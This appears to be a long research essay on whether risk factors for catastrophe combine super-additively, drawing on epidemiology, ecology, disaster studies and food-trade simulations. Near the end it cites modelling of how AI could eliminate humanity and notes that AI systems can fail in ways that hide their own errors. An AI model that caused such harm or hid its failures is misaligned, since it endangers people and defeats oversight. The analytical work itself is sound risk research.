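Katsoulis and Bamia directly estimated the interactions between smoking, obesity and poor adherence to a Mediterranean diet in a study of 15,903 Greek women, 1,204 of whom died during follow-up. Each factor alone raised the death rate by between a third and a half. Any two together seemed to do less harm than the sum of their separate effects. For example, obesity and a poor diet together raised the death rate by about 46 per cent, hardly more than the 43 per cent for a poor diet alone. But all three together made the death rate about 3.5 times as high, an increase of more than the sum of their separate effects.

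This would fit a theory in which people can cope with two problems but not three. It would also mean that studying pairs could mislead us about larger combinations. But the estimates are very uncertain. The total excess over the sum of the separate effects was 1.2 times the baseline death rate, with a plausible range of −0.43 to 2.82, so the true effect could easily be additive.

### Is one factor alone mild?

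Compensation implies that a single factor should do fairly little harm while everything else is in order. High blood pressure roughly fits this, since it nearly doubled the odds of a heart attack in INTERHEART. But in the 1979 figures, smoking alone made death from lung cancer eleven times as common.

The yearly rates can understate the danger. If they stayed constant for 40 years and nobody died of anything else, about 0.4 per cent of people with neither exposure would die of lung cancer, compared with 5 per cent of smokers and 21 per cent of smokers who worked with asbestos. Most smokers would not die of lung cancer, so their bodies' defences compensate to some extent, but much less well than non-smokers' do.

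Single factors can also do more total harm than combinations because they are more common. At the 1979 rates, lung cancer would kill about 37 people a year in a group of 30,000 smokers who had never worked with asbestos, and about 3 a year in a group of 500 smokers who had. The combination is almost five times as deadly per person as smoking alone, but a public health service that focused only on people with both risk factors would miss most of the deaths.

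Research on children comes closer to the pattern Baumann expects. In the 1970s, the psychiatrist Michael Rutter reported that children with only one of six family problems, such as severe marital conflict or an overcrowded home, were no more likely to have a psychiatric disorder than children with none. Two problems together raised the rate about fourfold. But in a 2005 study that followed a group of American children, Karen Appleyard and colleagues found that behaviour problems increased steadily with the number of risks, with no sign of a threshold.

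In *Multiple risk exposure as a potential explanatory mechanism*, Evans and Kim consider it well established that several risk factors are worse for health than one. This is a weaker claim than Baumann's, because it would be true even if the effects only added up. They note that most studies score each factor 0 or 1 and add the scores, which doesn't show which factors interact. Most studies also measure behaviour rather than physical health.

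Their review has clearer evidence on how often risk factors coincide. In a national survey of American families with children, 27 per cent of people in poor families faced two or more of nine hardships, such as eviction or not having enough food, compared with 3 per cent of people in other families. Poverty makes many of these hardships more likely at once, and Baumann's factors may have shared causes too.

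### Why the shares add up to more than 100 per cent

When factors interact, several of them can each be responsible for the same death. Our World in Data's *Why isn’t it possible to sum up the death toll* (2023) describes five imaginary people who died after exposure to some mixture of hepatitis C, smoking and alcohol. Removing hepatitis C alone would have prevented three of the deaths, or 60 per cent. Removing smoking alone would also have prevented 60 per cent. But removing both would have prevented 80 per cent, not 120, because at least two of the people would have survived if either factor had been absent.

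The explanation is that people can cope with some damage. Cells, for instance, have checkpoints that stop many mutations from leading to cancer, but enough mutations can overwhelm them. If a person is only just over the limit, removing any one of several exposures may save them.

The 1979 asbestos figures show the same thing. Among asbestos workers who smoked, eliminating asbestos would have cut the death rate from 602 to 123, or by 80 per cent, and eliminating smoking would have cut it to 58, or by 90 per cent. These reductions add up to 170 per cent, but eliminating both exposures would have cut the rate by 98 per cent. This assumes that the two exposures caused all of the differences in death rates.

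For two factors, the separate shares add up to more than the joint share exactly when the joint effect is super-additive. The difference, measured in deaths, is the same excess that the RERI expresses relative to the baseline. Ord's remark that the contributions of existential risk factors needn't sum to 100 per cent is therefore closely related to Baumann's claim. If we knew that removing either polarisation or weak law enforcement alone would prevent 60 per cent of the risk, and that removing both would prevent 80 per cent, we would also know that their joint effect was super-additive.

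The reverse happens when each factor is enough to cause the harm by itself. Someone who has taken fatal doses of two poisons would still die if only one were removed. The share of the harm attributed to each poison separately is then zero, while the share attributed to both together is 100 per cent. A researcher who looked only at the effect of removing one poison at a time might conclude that neither was dangerous.

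### Stressors in ecology

In ecology, a stressor is anything that harms organisms or ecosystems, such as pollution, warming or a new predator. Ecologists can run experiments that would be unethical with people. Usually, some tanks or plots receive one stressor, some another, some both and some neither. Ecologists call the joint effect synergistic if it is larger than predicted from the separate effects, and antagonistic if it is smaller.

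Caitlin Crain, Kristy Kroeker and Benjamin Halpern reviewed 171 such studies of marine and coastal ecosystems in 2008. They classified 36 per cent of the joint effects as synergistic, 26 per cent as additive and 38 per cent as antagonistic. Michelle Jackson and colleagues did the same for fresh water in 2016, using 286 results from 88 papers. They found that 28 per cent were synergistic, 16 per cent additive and 41 per cent antagonistic. In the remaining 15 per cent, the joint effect went in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

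So two stressors together are often worse than the sum of their separate effects, but in fewer than half of cases. Emily Darling and Isabelle Côté found something similar in 2008 when they looked only at experiments on animal mortality, which is closer to catastrophe than slower growth is: about a third showed synergy.

One finding from the marine review is more favourable to Baumann. When studies added a third stressor, the interaction changed in about two thirds of cases, and the number of synergistic effects doubled. As in the Greek study, pairs may be a poor guide to larger combinations. But far fewer experiments have tested three stressors than two, and researchers may have picked trios they expected to interact.

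These shares also depend on the null model, which is the prediction for stressors that do not interact. Suppose that each of two stressors alone kills 40 per cent of the fish in a tank. An additive null model predicts that together they will kill 80 per cent, but this counts some fish twice, because either stressor alone would have killed them. A multiplicative null model assumes that the stressors act independently, so 60 per cent of the fish survive the first and 60 per cent of those survive the second, leaving 36 per cent alive and 64 per cent dead. If 70 per cent die, the effect is antagonistic under the additive model and synergistic under the multiplicative one.

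Ecologists often call the second model multiplicative, which can cause confusion because it multiplies chances of survival and so predicts less harm than adding would, while multiplying relative risks, as in medicine, predicts more. The results are also affected by the fact that a probability can't exceed 100 per cent. If each stressor alone killed 60 per cent of the fish, the additive model would predict that both together would kill 120 per cent, so the result would have to be classed as antagonism. This may account for some of the antagonism in ecology, but it is a poor reason to expect antagonism between risk factors for a rare catastrophe.

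Measurement error makes the classification even less reliable. In 2021, Benjamin Burgess and colleagues analysed 545 pairs of stressors from freshwater experiments. Additive effects were the most common result in individual experiments, but the pooled result was antagonistic. The team then simulated food chains with known interactions and found that realistic error could produce both results, even when synergy was common. An experiment with few tanks will often fail to detect an interaction, so researchers classify the effect as additive. The shares of synergistic, additive and antagonistic effects in these reviews are therefore rough estimates at best.

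### Mass extinctions

Nan Crystal Arens and Ian West tested a similar idea on a much larger scale in 2008. Their press-pulse hypothesis is that the greatest extinctions require both a press, which stresses ecosystems over many generations, and a pulse, which is sudden and kills widely. Huge volcanic eruptions that continue for hundreds of thousands of years are a press, and an asteroid impact is a pulse. A press might leave species with populations and ranges too small to recover from a pulse they would otherwise have survived.

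To test this, they divided roughly the past 250 million years into 73 intervals and compared the percentage of genera that died out in each. High extinction was most frequent in intervals with both large-scale volcanism and an impact. Intervals with only one of the two did not have significantly more extinction than usual. Larger craters were associated with more extinction only in intervals that also had volcanism.

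We would expect this if life can usually compensate for a single disaster. But the test has several weaknesses. The intervals last about 3.5 million years on average, so an eruption and an impact can share an interval without overlapping, or the impact can come first, before the eruption could have weakened any species. Few intervals contain both, so one or two famous extinctions can strongly affect the result. Arens and West also didn't test directly whether the combined effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects. Finding a significant effect for the combination but not for either cause alone doesn't show that it was.

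Volcanism and impacts also couldn't explain every period of high extinction. Arens and West therefore broadened the hypothesis to include other presses, such as changes in climate and sea level, and other pulses, such as a sudden loss of oxygen in the sea. The broader hypothesis is more plausible but harder to refute. The climate or the sea level almost always changes over several million years, so one can usually find a press after the fact.

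The best-known extinctions don't clearly support the hypothesis either. The end-Permian extinction, the largest, falls just before the period they studied. It coincided with enormous eruptions in Siberia, but researchers have found no generally accepted evidence of an impact. Most of the species seem to have disappeared within about 60,000 years, which suggests that volcanism can be a pulse as well as a press. The end-Cretaceous extinction, which killed the dinosaurs other than birds, coincided with both an impact and a long period of volcanism in India. But Pincelli Hull and colleagues argued in 2020 that much of the volcanic gas escaped well before the impact, and that the climate had already recovered. If they are right, the impact may have been enough by itself to cause the extinction.

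### From patients to a single civilisation

Calculating an RERI requires four risks: the risk with neither factor, with each factor alone, and with both. An epidemiologist estimates them by counting deaths among thousands of people in each group. There is only one human civilisation, and it hasn't yet suffered an s-risk or an existential catastrophe, so researchers can't estimate any of the four risks by counting. Nor could they run an experiment that assigned some civilisations to be polarised and others united.

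The result about relative risks that multiply applies to risks to civilisations as well as risks to lungs, but it is hard to know whether Baumann's factors multiply the risk. Ecology gives a reason for doubt, because stressors chosen from a fairly broad range interact in many different ways, and no one type of interaction can safely be assumed.

These fields are even less useful for estimating how large the effect would be. The RERI for asbestos and smoking is about 38 in one study and less than 1 in another set of studies, even though researchers could count the deaths and roughly measure the exposures. An analogy with these fields is unlikely to give a more precise estimate of the interaction between polarisation and inadequate security.

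Societies also differ from patients and fish in that they can notice a risk factor and reorganise in response. A government might strengthen its courts because politics has become more hostile, which would make the combination of risk factors less dangerous than history or biology would suggest. It might also do nothing until a second problem made reform impossible. Evidence on this has to come from societies, and the most useful cases are smaller disasters, because they have struck many countries, some with good institutions and some with bad ones.

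## Do institutions and spare capacity soften disasters, and when do they fail?

Rich countries have no fewer natural disasters than poor ones, but fewer of their people die in them. *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Kahn, 2005) found this pattern in the yearly disaster deaths of 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths. These results fit the idea that a society can compensate for a hazard it can't remove if it works well in other respects.

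They also imply a super-additive effect, almost by arithmetic. Suppose an earthquake kills 100 people in a well-governed country and would kill 1,000 in a badly governed one. Bad government causes no earthquake deaths without an earthquake, so the separate increases total 100, while the joint increase is 1,000. Advanced technology resembles the earthquake because Baumann's other factors can do little astronomical harm without it. But the example includes only one kind of bad government, so we can't infer from it whether polarisation and weak law enforcement together do more harm than the sum of their separate harms.

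Kahn's comparison also leaves some doubt about whether institutions or wealth saves lives, because rich countries tend to have better institutions. Money pays for stronger buildings and more ambulances whoever is in power. Repeated storms may also keep a country poor by destroying its roads and harvests.

### Repeated floods and droughts

Comparing two disasters in the same place avoids some of these problems, because the geography and much of the culture stay the same. In *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management*, Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues (2022) did this for 26 pairs of floods and 19 pairs of droughts, with the two events in each pair an average of 16 years apart. For each pair, they scored the changes in harm, hazard, exposure and vulnerability from −2 for a large decrease to +2 for a large increase.

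Vulnerability fell in 80 per cent of the pairs, for example because a city had set up an emergency agency or a better warning system. For floods, changes in harm correlated about as closely with changes in vulnerability as with changes in the hazard itself. For droughts, vulnerability and harm were not significantly correlated. One possible reason is that relief for one group can hurt another, as when farmers irrigate crops with water that a town needs for drinking.

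The second event was more hazardous than the first in 18 pairs. In seven of these, the second event was much more hazardous, which Kreibich and colleagues call unprecedented. Harm rose in six of those seven and fell in none. In the other eleven, the second event was only somewhat more hazardous, and harm rose in five, stayed about the same in four and fell in two.

| Floods | Hazard of the later flood | Damage from the earlier flood | Damage from the later flood |
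|---|---|---|---|
| Jakarta, 2007 and 2013 | Smaller | €1.3 billion | €0.76 billion |
| Barcelona, 1995 and 2018 | Somewhat larger | €33.6 million | €3.5 million |
| Danube in Germany and Austria, 2002 and 2013 | Somewhat larger | €4 billion | €2.32 billion |
| Malmö, 2014 and a few years earlier | Much larger | €6 million | €66 million |

Kreibich and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. The first is that levees, sewers and reservoirs work only up to a limit. In Malmö, rain overwhelmed the sewers and flooded basements across the city. Cape Town had added a new dam and had plans to restrict water use, but its previous drought had lasted two years and the next one lasted four. The reserves fell almost to zero, and the direct cost was about €180 million. The second is that governments usually improve their defences after a disaster, and people judge the danger by what they have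 lived through.

Defences can also attract people into danger. A levee encourages building on the flood plain, and a reservoir encourages farming that needs more water. Suppose a new levee cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 10 to 2 per cent, and the number of houses behind it then grows from 1,000 to 3,000. The average number of flooded houses falls from 100 to 60 a year, so the levee is worth having, but each flood now hits three times as many houses.

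Barcelona and the Danube region did better through large investments, improved warnings and closer cooperation between authorities. Barcelona spent about €136 million on structures alone, and the Danube countries spent about €3.6 billion in total. Both sums are larger than the fall in damage between each place's two floods, but that fall understates the benefit because the later flood would presumably have been more destructive than the earlier one without the investment. Neither case was in the unprecedented group. Kreibich and colleagues think the same measures may help against unprecedented events if governments take them in advance, but they had no example of this.

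The scores involve a lot of judgement, the pairs aren't a random sample of the world's disasters, and only seven of the events were unprecedented. "Unprecedented" also only means much worse than the earlier event in the pair, so some of these places may have seen as bad a flood a century ago. Still, the pattern is what we'd expect if compensation works well within a familiar range and poorly outside it. That matters for s-risks, which would be outside anybody's experience.

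### Trust, corruption and COVID-19

COVID-19 tested almost every government at about the same time. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) compared 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. They looked separately at infections per person, which depend more on prevention, and at the share of infected people who died, which depends more on treatment. They first adjusted for conditions mostly outside a government's control in a pandemic, such as altitude, income and the age of the population, then checked whether the remaining differences were related to preparedness, healthcare, politics or trust.

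Official measures of preparedness predicted almost nothing about how countries fared. Countries that scored well on the Global Health Security Index, for example, had neither fewer infections nor a lower death rate among the infected. Measures of healthcare capacity did no better. Democracy and government effectiveness were also poor predictors, which is surprising given Kahn's results.

Trust predicted infections much better. If the relationship is causal, raising trust in other people everywhere to at least the Danish level might have prevented about 40 per cent of infections, with a plausible range of 24 to 51 per cent. The same change in trust in government might have prevented about 13 per cent. Countries with less corruption also had fewer infections. None of these conditions was related to the death rate among the infected. A plausible explanation is that people who trust each other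 may be more willing to keep their distance or get vaccinated, but trust does little for a patient already in hospital.

But the relationship may not be causal. Countries with little trust tend to have more inequality and corruption, and Bollyky and colleagues tested each condition separately, so they can't tell which one matters. The surveys of trust ran from 2017 to 2021, so in some countries a successful response may have raised trust rather than resulted from it. Some of the infection figures are estimates from a model. Even after all the adjustments, most of the variation in infections between countries remained unexplained.

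Later studies support parts of this picture. *Explaining international differences in excess mortality due to Covid-19* (2025) used Bayesian model averaging, which runs many statistical models with different combinations of explanations and gives more weight to the models that fit better. It found that the rule of law and control of corruption were robust predictors of excess mortality, the number of deaths above the normally expected level. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (2024) found lower mortality where people trusted each other more. Its surveys ended in 2018, so the pandemic can't have influenced the answers.

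The evidence from Germany is more mixed. According to *Regional patterns of excess mortality in Germany during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025), states with more trust in institutions had lower excess mortality in the first year, but mortality then increased more in those states in each of the next two years. The larger increase from the first year to the second is partly to be expected, because a state with few deaths in the first year starts from a lower base. The increase from the second year to the third is harder to explain that way. Trust may have postponed some deaths without preventing them. But Germany has only 16 states, and a few unusual ones could easily produce this pattern.

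The pandemic is reasonable evidence that a favourable social condition can reduce the harm from a disaster. It is also a reason not to assume we know which condition will help, because the measures experts had designed for the purpose were the ones that failed to predict anything. A list of risk factors drawn up in advance may have the same problem.

None of this tests the rest of Baumann's argument. Bollyky and colleagues assumed that the conditions acted independently, partly because they lacked the data for a more complicated model. Someone could use a similar dataset to test whether low trust did more damage in corrupt countries than in less corrupt ones. With so few countries and such closely related conditions, the answer would probably be very uncertain.

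### The seventeenth century

In *Global Crisis* (2013), the historian Geoffrey Parker describes how unusually cold weather and failed harvests coincided with wars and rebellions across much of Europe and Asia in the middle of the seventeenth century. China's Ming dynasty faced drought, famine, rebellion and Manchu attacks in its last years, and fell in 1644. Parker argues that bad weather and bad policy made each other worse. Rulers kept demanding taxes for their wars when the harvest had failed, which drove hungry subjects to rebel.

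Japan also had cold weather and a serious famine in the early 1640s, but it avoided the general breakdown. Parker partly credits the Tokugawa government, which kept out of foreign wars and acted to relieve the famine. Luck also helped, because long civil wars in the previous century had held down the population, which left more land per person when the harvests failed.

Japan shows that a society could get through the cold without collapsing, but not that good government was the reason, because Japan was also an island with no powerful enemy on its border. We would also need comparable regions that had war without the cold to find out whether cold and war together were worse than the sum of their separate effects. Such regions are hard to find because the cold affected most of the northern hemisphere.

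### A model of the world's food trade

Researchers can make the missing comparisons in a simulation by running the same world with one shock, the other, both or neither. *Adaptive Shock Compensation in the Multi-layer Network of Global Food Production* (Baum, Laber and colleagues, 2025) does this for 123 agricultural products in 192 countries.

In each round of the simulation, countries produce food, sometimes out of other food, as when farmers feed grain to cattle. They then trade with one another, and finally divide what they have between further production, exports and other uses. A shock sets one country's output of one product to zero for all ten rounds. The loss is how much less is available per person at the end than there would have been without the shock.

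Baum and colleagues then let countries respond to shortages as real countries have. In data going back to 1992, they found over 2,300 cases where a country's supply of a product, previously fairly stable, fell by more than 26 per cent and more than 1,000 tonnes in a single year. They measured how trade and production changed afterwards, and found that countries mostly bought more from suppliers they already had.

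In the simulation, a country that loses more than 26 per cent of a product adjusts its trade and production in line with those past changes. The multiplier for Syrian imports from Turkey is 13.31, and the model scales it by the size of the shortage. If Syria lost 30 per cent of a product, its share of Turkey's exports would be multiplied by 0.3 × 13.31, or about four. Turkey can't export more than it has, so the model shrinks every customer's share to fit. If Syria is still short in the next round, it also imports more of similar products. A country short of rice, for example, tries to import about 13 per cent more wheat.

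To see how two shocks combine, Baum and colleagues calculate what they call the superposition impact:

SI = L₁₂ − (L₁ + L₂)

L₁ and L₂ are the losses from each shock alone, and L₁₂ is the loss from both. As in the test for risks, a positive result means the effect is super-additive and a negative result means it is sub-additive, but here the baseline loss is zero.

The main example combines the total losses of Indian rice and Ukrainian wheat. The table gives the superposition impact in kilograms per person worldwide.

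| Shocks | The shocked products | All foods |
|---|---|---|
| Indian rice and Ukrainian wheat, no adaptation | 0 | 0 |
| Indian rice and Ukrainian wheat, with adaptation | −0.05 | 14.09 |
| 1,000 random pairs, with adaptation (average) | 0.09 | 5.18 |
| Brazilian and American soybeans, with adaptation | −20 | 1,717 |

If countries don't adapt, the two shocks together cause exactly the sum of their separate losses. This result reflects the model's design more than how food systems behave. In the model, harvests don't require other foods as inputs, and each later step passes on a fixed share of whatever comes in, so the two losses add up without interacting.

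Once countries adapt, the two shocks together cause very slightly smaller losses of rice and wheat than the sum of their separate losses, but larger losses across all foods. Baum and colleagues don't break this down into causes, but the model's rules suggest at least two. A country that loses 15 per cent of its grain in either shock alone is below the threshold for responding. If both shocks hit and it loses 30 per cent, it competes for imports and holds back exports, which leaves its neighbours with less grain. A country can also protect its grain supply by using less grain to produce other foods, such as meat, which reduces the supply of those foods.

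### How large is the effect?

The extra 14 kilograms per person are only about 0.1 per cent of the available volume, which implies a total of about 14 tonnes of food per person, far more than anyone eats. The total is so high because it counts maize fed to chickens once as maize and again as chicken, and counts exported food in both the exporting and importing countries. The extra 14 kilograms therefore don't mean that each person eats 14 kilograms less food.

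Baum and colleagues drew the random pairs from the 100 largest exporting sectors of primary products and required both products in a pair to belong to the same group, so that one might replace the other. The average effect across all foods was 5.18 kilograms per person, or about 0.04 per cent of the available volume. An average this far from zero would be fairly unlikely if the true average were zero (p = 0.038). The effect was close to zero for most pairs but very large for a few.

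The most striking of these was a simultaneous loss of the Brazilian and American soybean harvests. The loss of soybeans was smaller than the sum of the separate losses, but across all foods the combination destroyed an additional 12 per cent of the available volume. If this pair came up once in the 1,000 draws, it accounts for about 1.7 of the average 5.18 kilograms, or a third. The average is therefore a poor guide to a typical pair. Adding up the separate losses would be a good approximation for most pairs but badly wrong for a few.

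*Structural robustness of the international food supply network under external shocks* (2025) found something similar with a different method. The trade network for staple foods withstood moderate disruptions but could collapse under extreme shocks to key suppliers such as the United States and India. Of the four staples in the study, soybeans had the least robust network. Both studies suggest that which suppliers fail matters more than how many.

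### Compensation at someone else's expense

Baumann argues that combinations of risk factors are dangerous because the second factor removes what would have compensated for the first. In the food model, a combination is worse than the sum of the factors' separate effects only when countries do compensate. The two ideas are compatible, because a second shock can exhaust a society's spare capacity only if the society has some.

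A super-additive effect also doesn't mean that adapting was a mistake. Without adaptation, two shocks might each cause 10 units of damage alone and 20 together. If adaptation reduces the damage to 6 for each shock alone and 15 for both together, the combined damage is now 3 more than the sum of the separate damages, but there is less damage than before whether one shock happens or both.

In the case of Indian rice, however, adaptation prevented only about 1 per cent of the world's losses and mostly changed who bore them. The United Arab Emirates and Djibouti both import nearly all of their rice, at least three quarters of it from India. The Emirates made up some of the shortfall from Vietnam and Thailand, but Djibouti found no new suppliers and lost up to 323 kilograms per person, the most of any country.

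Countries with a high score on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, lost 14.2 per cent less rice with adaptation than without it. Countries with a low score lost more with adaptation, probably 4.8 per cent more, the figure in both the results and the discussion, although the abstract gives 5.8 per cent. Supplies of wheat are more diverse than supplies of rice, and in the case of Ukrainian wheat almost every affected country lost less when countries could adapt, including Lebanon, which gets about 71 per cent of its imported wheat from Ukraine.

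Baumann writes as if society were a single agent that can compensate for a risk factor. The rice example suggests that it matters which part of society compensates and who is harmed as a result. A response can look successful in every country that has the means to respond, yet leave the total harm almost unchanged.

### Stocks, prices and fixed recipes

The model leaves out several things that could change how shocks combine, including food stocks. In *Reserves and trade jointly determine exposure to food supply shocks*, Marchand, Carr and colleagues (2016) studied cereals over 17 years and found that changes in the distribution of reserves mattered as much as the growth of trade. Like other buffers, stocks would soften any single shock but could make the effect of two shocks more super-additive.

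Production in the model is linear, so the effect of losing an input is always proportional to the amount lost. Many real processes need their inputs in fixed proportions. If a farmer's feed must be half maize and half soybean meal, losing 30 per cent of either cuts feed by 30 per cent, and so does losing 30 per cent of both. For inputs like these, the combined effect of two losses is smaller than the sum of their separate effects. The model may therefore overstate the interaction in some places and understate it in others.

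Countries in the model also adjust only twice and never run short of fertiliser, and a shock always destroys the whole harvest. India's restrictions in 2023 covered only some kinds of rice. The model has no prices, although in a real shortage prices largely decide who goes without.

Verschuur, Murgatroyd and colleagues (*Assessing the resilience of global grain supplies*, 2026) model maize, wheat, rice and soybeans in 177 countries, including both prices and stocks. Their three shocks resemble the events of 2022 and 2023: a war that cuts Ukraine's supply to 60 per cent of normal and makes trade with the region more expensive, a jump in the cost of fertiliser, pesticide and diesel, and a series of trade bans. They ran each shock alone and all three together, each time with 54 years of weather.

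All three together raised the median price of wheat by about 52 per cent and that of soybeans by about 23 per cent. But the cost of fuel and fertiliser accounted for most of the effect in most regions, because farmers everywhere need them. In this case, knowing that energy prices were one of the problems would tell us much more than knowing that there were three. Low- and lower-middle-income countries had higher losses than richer ones for maize and soybeans, but not for wheat and rice.

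Verschuur and colleagues report figures that allow a rough check of how the combined shock interacts with bad weather, though they don't test whether the losses are additive. They measure harm as a fall in consumer surplus, the difference between what people are willing to pay for food and what they do pay.

| | Worst weather alone | All three shocks in median weather | Sum | All three shocks in the worst weather |
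|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 5% | 7.3% | 12.3% | 10–15% |
| Rice | 5% | 7.9% | 12.9% | 10–15% |
| Wheat | 5% | 16.5% | 21.5% | 15–20% |
| Soybeans | 10–15% | 8.2% | 18–23% | 15–20% |

The combined losses are close to the sum for maize and rice, and perhaps a little below it for wheat and soybeans. The comparison is crude because the worst-weather figures include only the countries that lose, while the median-weather figures subtract gains elsewhere. Verschuur and colleagues also modeled each crop separately, so a shortage of rice can't raise the demand for wheat. This excludes one way shocks could interact in Baum and colleagues' simulation.

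## How could interactions between civilisation-scale risks be modelled?

Baum and colleagues could tell whether two harvest failures together caused more loss than the sum of their separate losses because they measured a single kind of loss in a simulation they could rerun. Nobody can rerun civilisation, but anyone modelling its risks still has to choose what to measure. The obvious candidates are expected loss and the probability of a catastrophe, which behave quite differently when risks combine.

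### Expected loss and the chance of catastrophe

The expected loss is the average of the possible losses, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose a war and a pandemic each have a 10 per cent chance of happening this century, and each would kill 100 million people. Each has an expected loss of 10 million deaths, so the expected total is 20 million, whether the two events are unrelated, always coincide or never coincide.

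Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, state the general rule:

E(L₁ + L₂) = E(L₁) + E(L₂)

Here L₁ and L₂ are the losses and E means the expected value. The losses must be in the same units, cover the same period and not count any harm twice, so someone who dies in the war can't also be counted as a pandemic death. The rule holds whether or not the two losses are independent.

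The probability of a catastrophe, unlike the expected loss, depends on how often the events coincide. If a catastrophe means at least 150 million deaths, it takes both events to cause one. The chance of a catastrophe is then 1 per cent if the events are independent, 10 per cent if they always coincide and zero if they never do. Two modellers could therefore agree on the expected loss but disagree about the chance of catastrophe.

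Interaction affects the expected loss when one event changes how much harm the other does. Suppose the pandemic would kill 300 million people if it struck during the war, because the war had wrecked the hospitals. If the events are independent, the pandemic's expected loss rises from 10 million deaths to 12 million. If they always coincide, it rises to 30 million, and the expected total for both events is 40 million.

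The rule still holds in this example, since 40 million is the sum of 10 million and 30 million. But adding the war's death toll to a peacetime estimate of the pandemic's would be a mistake. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against adding up assessments that treat each risk in isolation. They propose writing the total loss as a function of all the disturbances together and of the links and responses that connect them, but they don't estimate such a function.

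Baumann's risk factors, such as polarisation, are conditions that change how likely various losses are and how large they would be. They aren't losses themselves, so he could be right even though expected losses always add. The addition rule applies within a polarised world and within a united one, but it doesn't determine how much worse the polarised world is. Testing his 2019 statement requires comparing expected losses between worlds, and testing his 2022 statement requires comparing probabilities.

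A modeller who chooses probability also has to define the event. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that humanity could permanently lose control of its future through gradual institutional change, without any acute disaster, and keep a separate term for such outcomes. Models of s-risks need a similar term, because a model that counted only wars, coups and accidents would miss an industry that slowly grew until it was creating suffering on an astronomical scale.

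### A logistic model

A logistic model is a convenient way to turn several risk factors into a probability between 0 and 1. Each factor adds something to a score *s*, and the probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The score is the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Adding 1.5 to the score therefore multiplies the odds by about 4.5, whatever the score was before.

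Suppose the log-odds of catastrophe are −4 with no risk factors, and each factor adds 1.5. The probability of catastrophe is then 1.8 per cent with no factors, 7.6 with one, 26.9 with two, 62.2 with three and 88.1 with four. The model has no interaction terms, yet it easily passes both of Baumann's tests, since catastrophe is 11.6 times as likely with four factors as with one, and 3.5 times as likely with two as with one.

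The successive increases are 5.8, 19.3, 35.4 and 25.8 percentage points. Overall, the risk grows much faster than the number of factors, but the last increase is smaller than the one before because the probability is approaching 100 per cent.

These results depend heavily on the starting score, which is the score with no factors. In the next table, only the starting score changes, and the effect of each factor stays at 1.5.

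| Number of factors | Starting score −8 | Starting score −4 | Starting score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 1.8% | 50.0% |
| One | 0.15% | 7.6% | 81.8% |
| Two | 0.67% | 26.9% | 95.3% |
| Three | 2.9% | 62.2% | 98.9% |
| Four | 11.9% | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| Four factors relative to one | 79 | 11.6 | 1.2 |

Three researchers could therefore agree on how each factor changes the odds, and that no two factors interact on that scale, yet answer Baumann's question differently because they disagree about the baseline.

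Sienicki and Sienicki use a logistic formula to illustrate how AI risks might combine. Their score has a starting value, a term for each factor and an interaction term for each pair. They reject the simpler approach of multiplying the factors, because a single factor at zero would make the whole score zero. Yet an AI system that couldn't keep itself running might still do lasting damage with one action.

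They also warn that a positive interaction term doesn't guarantee a positive interaction in the final output. For example, if two factors in the right-hand column of the table have an interaction term of +0.5, the probability with both is 97.1 per cent. That is a joint rise of 47 points, but the separate rises add up to 64, so the effect is sub-additive even though the term is positive. In the middle column, an interaction term of −0.5 gives a joint rise of 16 points, but the separate rises add up to 12, so the effect is super-additive even though the term is negative. Asking an expert whether two factors "interact" is therefore useless unless the question specifies the scale.

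Sienicki and Sienicki's formula expresses a hypothesis about how risks interact, but they haven't fitted it to any data. They say that neither its form nor its coefficients are calibrated, and that they have no way of converting its scores into probabilities of catastrophe.

### Four ways to find the numbers

| Method | What people supply | What it produces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | A probability for every combination of factors | Every joint effect | The number of judgements doubles with each new factor |
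| Fault tree or Bayesian network | A diagram of causes, and probabilities for each part | The probability of catastrophe and the main routes to it | The diagram may settle in advance how factors combine |
| Cross-impact analysis | A probability for each event, and its effect on every other event | How often events occur together | It usually covers only pairs |
| Simulation | Rules and starting conditions | A range of outcomes over many runs | The result may follow from untested rules |

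The most direct model is a full table of experts' risk estimates for every combination of factors. Four factors that are each present or absent give 16 combinations. The table makes no assumption about how factors combine, so any pattern in it comes from the experts. A logistic model with terms for single factors and pairs needs only 11 numbers for four factors, but it leaves out any effect specific to three or four factors occurring together.

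With *n* factors there are 2ⁿ combinations, so six factors have 64, ten have 1,024 and twenty have more than a million. At five minutes per estimate, an expert would need about 85 hours to fill in the table for ten factors, and would presumably become less careful long before finishing. Factors that vary in degree produce even more combinations. If each of four factors can be absent, moderate or severe, there are 81 combinations instead of 16.

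#### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

Engineers developed fault trees to estimate the chance of a rare disaster from the chances of its causes. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards through its possible causes, connecting them with logical gates. An AND gate requires all of its inputs to happen, while an OR gate requires at least one. Suppose an s-risk requires advanced technology AND either a cruel ruler OR a profitable industry that causes suffering. If these are independent and have probabilities of 30, 10 and 20 per cent, the OR gate gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 per cent, and the AND gate multiplies this by 0.3 to give 8.4 per cent.

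The tree also gives the smallest combinations that are sufficient for disaster, which engineers call minimal cut sets. Here they are technology with the ruler, and technology with the industry. They are much the same as the minimal sets of causes that VanderWeele and Richardson study.

If the analyst replaced the OR gate with an AND gate, the same three probabilities would give a risk of 0.6 per cent, fourteen times lower. Factors tend to be super-additive in a tree made up mostly of AND gates and sub-additive in one made up mostly of OR gates. A fault tree is therefore good for calculating the consequences of a view about how factors combine, but it can't provide evidence for that view.

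*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's success to the nuclear and aerospace industries, where engineers can specify most of the ways a system might fail. A 1975 reactor safety study was the first to use fault trees on a large scale. It also used event trees, which start with an initial accident and trace what follows as each safety system works or fails. Jackson and colleagues consider these methods a poor fit for AI systems without major changes, because AI systems operate in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide their own errors. The same problem seems at least as serious for whole societies, which nobody designed.

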